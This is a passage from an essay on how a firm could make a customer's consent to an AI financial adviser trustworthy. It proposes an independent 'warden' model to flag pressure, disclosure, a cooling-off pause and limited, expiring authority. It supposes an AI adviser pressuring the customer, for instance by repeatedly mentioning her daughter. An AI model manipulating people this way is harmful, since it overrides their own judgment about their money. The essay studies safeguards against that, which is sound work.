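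Publishing the principles still helps because it lets people tell which of the model's behaviours are intended, as Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, points out. OpenAI also released prompts for testing whether models follow an earlier version of its Spec, as *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. Such prompts can reveal what a model writes, but DeepMind's results suggest that this is a poor guide to how much it influences people. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the current Spec, according to Newsroom America. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. One such case is whether an adviser may mention Ruth's daughter a fourth time.

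### What it would take to rely on Ruth's yes

Ruth's firm doesn't have to wait for a training method that solves all this. It could change how the adviser obtains her agreement.

1. Before the conversation, an independent service asks Ruth to write down what she wants for her savings and any rules she follows. This takes her ten minutes and gives a tester evidence of her earlier views. The adviser mustn't see the note, because it could reveal what she is afraid of.
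2. During the conversation, a warden from another supplier watches for pressure. The firm has to pay for a second model, and false alarms may put some people off good advice, as they did in the warden experiment.
3. Before offering the form, the adviser says plainly that it will move her money without asking her each time. Some customers who would have been happy with the arrangement will refuse on hearing this.
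4. The adviser then stops. Ruth receives the transcript with the pressure marked, an explanation of how the firm earns money, and a rival's statement. A week later, she gets a blank form. If delegating would save her £200 a year, the delay costs her less than £4. But some people who want the arrangement will never get round to signing.
5. If she signs, the authorisation covers a tenth of her savings for the first three months and expires after a year unless she renews it. She has to think about money more often than she may want to, and the firm loses customers who would otherwise have stayed through inertia.

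This would be excessive for a £50 transfer that Ruth could reverse the next day. The plain statement in the third step would probably be enough. For an authorisation she couldn't cancel for five years, even all five steps might not be enough, because she would still be bound by it whatever she learned afterwards.

The firm can build the plain statement, the pause and the expiry date into its software, and an auditor can check that they work. But it shouldn't choose the warden, the rival or the person who marks the transcript, since it earns more if they miss something. Charging Ruth a flat fee for the conversation, whatever she decided, would reduce that conflict of interest, because the firm would have less reason to keep whichever version of the adviser collected the most signatures. Ruth would then have to pay for the advice even if she left her money where it was.
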